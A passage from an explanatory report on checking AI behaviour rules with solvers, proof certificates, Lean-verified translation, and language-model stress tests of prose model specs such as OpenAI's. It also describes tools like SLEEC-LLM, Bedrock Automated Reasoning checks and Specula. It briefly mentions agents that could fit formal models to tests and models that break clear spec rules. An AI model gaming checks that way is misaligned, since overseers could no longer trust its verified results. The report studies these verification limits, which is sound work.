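| Do the rules allow a listed harm? | Unsatisfiable | Only a proof, if the solver supplies one |
| Is the rule redundant, so that deleting it is safe? | Unsatisfiable | Only a proof, if the solver supplies one |

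The examples a solver returns are easy to verify. Given the condition *a* × *b* = 1, CVC4 once returned *a* = −3/2 and *b* = −1/2, whose product is 3/4. Anyone can catch that error by multiplying. Similarly, a short program can test a returned trace against each curtain rule.

Z3 made the more dangerous mistake on a formula that divided by a variable. The standard for solver input allows a division by zero to have any value, so the formula had a solution, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable". If this happened in a check for a listed harm, the authors would believe that their rules excluded the harm, and they would have no trace showing otherwise.

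### Proofs that a small program can check

A proof certificate solves this problem by recording each step that leads to "unsatisfiable". In the first section's example, the solver looked for a delay *x* with *x* ≤ 20 and *x* > 30. The certificate needs only one instruction, which is to add these two conditions:

*x* + 30 < 20 + *x*, and therefore 30 < 20

The checking program confirms that both conditions are in the query, adds them, and checks that the result is false. This check doesn't depend on how the solver chose them. Certificates for larger problems can be very long, but each step is simple. If the solver has a bug, it may fail to produce a valid certificate, but a correct checking program won't accept an invalid one.

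Proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking mathematical proofs, work similarly. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, explains that Lean constructs a proof with elaborate search methods and checks it with a small independent kernel. A language model can therefore write the proof without weakening the guarantee, which is why ARIA's programme allows AI agents to write proofs.

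A certificate shows that a formula has no solution, but not that the formula means the same thing as the rule. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) warns that subtle mistakes in turning a Cedar policy into a formula can silently make an analysis wrong, and that testing alone often misses them. SymCert addresses this with a translator proved correct in Lean.

But Cedar's proofs don't cover every step. The presentation *Lean* says that Cedar's analysis queries have proofs of correctness, but the "SMT encoder and solver are trusted". The encoder writes the translated policy in the solver's input language. A bug like the one in Z3 could therefore still produce a wrong answer, and catching the error would require a certificate from the solver.

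Even Cedar, a small language, needed several kinds of check. Shah (2024) reports in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* that comparing Cedar's working program with a formal model on random inputs exposed 25 bugs, and that failed proof attempts exposed four more. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* says that building the model in Lean and proving its main properties took about six months.

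### From prose to logic

A correct answer about the wrong formula can mislead people more than no answer would. In one analysis that Li and colleagues cite, about a quarter of a robot system's failed attempts involved a success condition that was missing from the instructions or contradicted them.

The main difficulty with relying on solvers is that developers train many leading language models on guidelines written in prose. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, includes the instruction "assume best intentions". Anthropic's Constitutional AI used 58 written principles, and Dantas and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that a model complies with any of them, because they have no formal meaning. In a post for financial firms, AWS itself says that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and isn't suitable for subjective decisions.

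Language models can translate prose into logic, but the result often has correct syntax and a different meaning from the original. Dantas and colleagues found that leading models write temporal logic formulas with correct syntax more than 90 per cent of the time. Their evidence about meaning comes from a benchmark in a different language, PDDL, which describes planning problems. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1 per cent of the time, but only 24.8 per cent of its descriptions meant the same as the reference answer. The best model with special training matched the reference's meaning 34.2 per cent of the time.

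These figures come from one benchmark, so Dantas and colleagues give them their lowest certainty rating. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a similar gap for temporal logic. GPT-4o's formulas had correct syntax 67.4 per cent of the time and the right meaning 8.3 per cent of the time. With five examples, these figures rose to 78.2 and 14.7 per cent. The most common mistake was using names for events or conditions that didn't match the supplied list, or inventing new ones. A simple program can reject invented names, so the low scores exaggerate the danger. Formulas that use the right names but have the wrong meaning are more worrying, because checking the names would not catch them.

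These errors are also hard to measure, because a solver can compare two formulas only if they use the same vocabulary. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) therefore uses language models to judge whether translations preserve the meaning, and compares their judgments with an expert audit. This means that evaluating the translator also depends on machine learning.

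A translator can also make the same mistake twice. Suppose the authors write a ban, "The robot does not open the curtain for an under-dressed user", and list the corresponding harm, "The robot opens the curtain for an under-dressed user". A language model might take "for" to mean "at the request of" in both sentences. The formal ban and the formal harm would then both cover only openings that the user requested. The solver would correctly return "unsatisfiable", and the authors would think the user was protected. But the formal rules would let the robot open the curtain on an under-dressed user who had not asked.

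If the model had misread only the ban, the solver would have found this trace. Translating the rules and the harms separately, preferably with different people or models, is therefore safer. Separate translation does not help with prose that no formula captures. If developers translate "assume best intentions" into logic but train the AI system on the original sentence, a solver's result applies only to the translation.

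### Searching a prose specification with language models

The alternative is to search the prose directly. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this on a large scale:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization".
2. Three language models wrote user requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. With variants that pushed towards one value, this gave more than 410,000 scenarios.
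3. Twelve models answered. One of them, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote the scale for scoring how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6.
4. The team used the spread of these scores to find requests on which the models disagreed.

Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge rated an answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the majority rating was used. In 1.1 per cent of a random sample of scenarios, none of the five OpenAI models gave a clearly compliant answer. The figure was 5.1 per cent for scenarios where those five models disagreed strongly with one another.

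Zhang and colleagues examined examples and found real problems in the text of the Model Spec. In one kind of case, refusing a request violates the instruction to assume good intentions, while answering it violates a safety principle. This resembles a situational conflict, but it can't be proved because "good intentions" has no exact meaning. In other cases, very different answers all passed. When a user asked for help with self-defence tools, every model refused to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggested legal alternatives. The Model Spec didn't indicate which response was better.

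The judges often disagreed about what the text required. One user asked for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. The answer listed other topics and contained no false statements, so o3 judged it compliant. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omissions breached the requirement to be factual. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed 68 to 77 per cent of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

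The results depend heavily on how the verdicts are combined. Among the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7 per cent of cases by majority vote. When a single judge's objection was enough to count as a failure, the figure was 49.4 per cent. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models tested. It flagged 35.5 per cent of answers, close to Gemini's 36.5 per cent and well below Claude's 48.1 per cent. It is unclear from these totals whether o3 was too lenient with its own answers.

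Such a search can find contradictions, unclear words and missing guidance. It cannot establish that none remain:

- Three thousand values form about 4.5 million pairs, so the search sampled only about 3 per cent of them. It also wasn't designed to look for conflicts that need three values.
- The models refused to write many dangerous requests, so serious biological and chemical risks are underrepresented.
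- If all the models misread a principle in the same way, they won't disagree, and the filter will pass over the case.
- Five models can all break a perfectly clear rule because their training failed, so a person has to read each flagged case before blaming the text.

If a language model reports a contradiction in a specification and gives a concrete scenario, people can check the report by reading the scenario, regardless of how the model found it. A report of no contradiction gives them nothing to examine. Developers can therefore use learned models to look for faults in any specification, but should not treat a model's failure to find any as evidence comparable to a proof.

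### Letting a model propose and a solver decide

Many recent tools divide the work this way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating language models as assistants and checking the specifications they write for correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, agreement with observed behaviour, and a clear link to the original requirements. Exact tools can do much of this checking, but judging whether a formula expresses the original requirement still depends on what the requirement means. Each of the four tools below leaves a different step unchecked.

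The tool in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* uses GPT-4 to suggest relations between terms that a solver can't infer from their names, such as that muting notifications prevents a warning from reaching the user. A logic-based program removes contradictions among the suggestions, and the people who wrote the rules review the rest. A solver then checks the rules with the accepted relations added.

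Only the human review tests whether a suggestion is true. Suppose the model proposes that under-dressed users never ask for an open curtain. This is plausible and contradicts nothing, so a busy reviewer might accept it even if it is false. The false relation would then act as a false assumption about the environment. The solver would exclude every trace in which an under-dressed user asks, and would report that no harm can follow from such a request.

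*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* describes SLEEC-LLM, in which a model checker finds conflicting rules and a language model explains the counterexample in plain English and suggests two repairs. In a small study, two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to fix a set of four rules with the language model's help. One group finished in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Without the language model, both groups had fixed half of a second set when time ran out. Both groups used the language model first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

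The model checker can confirm that a repair has removed the conflict, but not that the new rules still protect anyone. The language model may suggest deleting a rule, which often removes a conflict by removing the protection. The study counted resolved conflicts and didn't assess the quality of the repairs. Repeating the check for listed harms after each repair would catch some bad repairs.

**Answers from a chatbot.** Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the product uses the method of Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. It works in four steps:

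1. The service extracts variables and rules from a document such as a staff handbook and translates them into logic, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains.
2. The customer tests the rules with generated scenarios and sample questions and answers.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into premises and claims. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation* lists a confidence score from 0 to 1 for this translation.
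4. A solver checks the claims against the premises and the rules. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* identifies it as cvc5, the successor to CVC4.

The guarantee covers only the last step, the solver's check. Suppose a handbook grants extra leave after a year of full-time work, but the translation has a variable only for months of employment. If the chatbot tells someone who has worked half-time for 14 months that they qualify, the solver will confirm the wrong answer. The customer's tests will catch this error only if they include a part-time employee. Each generated rule also has a plain-language version, which is easier to review, but a reviewer who reads only that version hasn't checked the formula.

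**Bugs in large programs.** Cheng and colleagues' system, Specula, hands the most work to language models. AI agents read a program's code and documentation, then write a formal model of it and a list of invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. A model checker searches the formal model for violations, and Specula tries to reproduce each one in the real program. To stop the agents from fitting the formal model to the tests, Specula requires it to allow behaviour recorded from the real program, and any forbidden state the model checker finds must be one the program can reach. Cheng and colleagues found and reproduced 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems. They reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68.

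Reproducing a bug shows that the program behaves as the model predicts. It doesn't show that the invariant is what the developers want, and no exact tool checks that. For the database MongoDB, the usual invariant would require data to be in permanent storage on most servers before the system reports it as saved. Specula's agents found from the project's history that the developers had deliberately allowed a faster setting without this guarantee, so they wrote a weaker invariant. But in another project, the agents might mistake an old bug for a design decision and write an invariant that permits it, and the model checker would then report no violation. Specula requires its agents to record the code, comment or discussion behind each invariant, so a developer can read it and decide whether the behaviour was intended.
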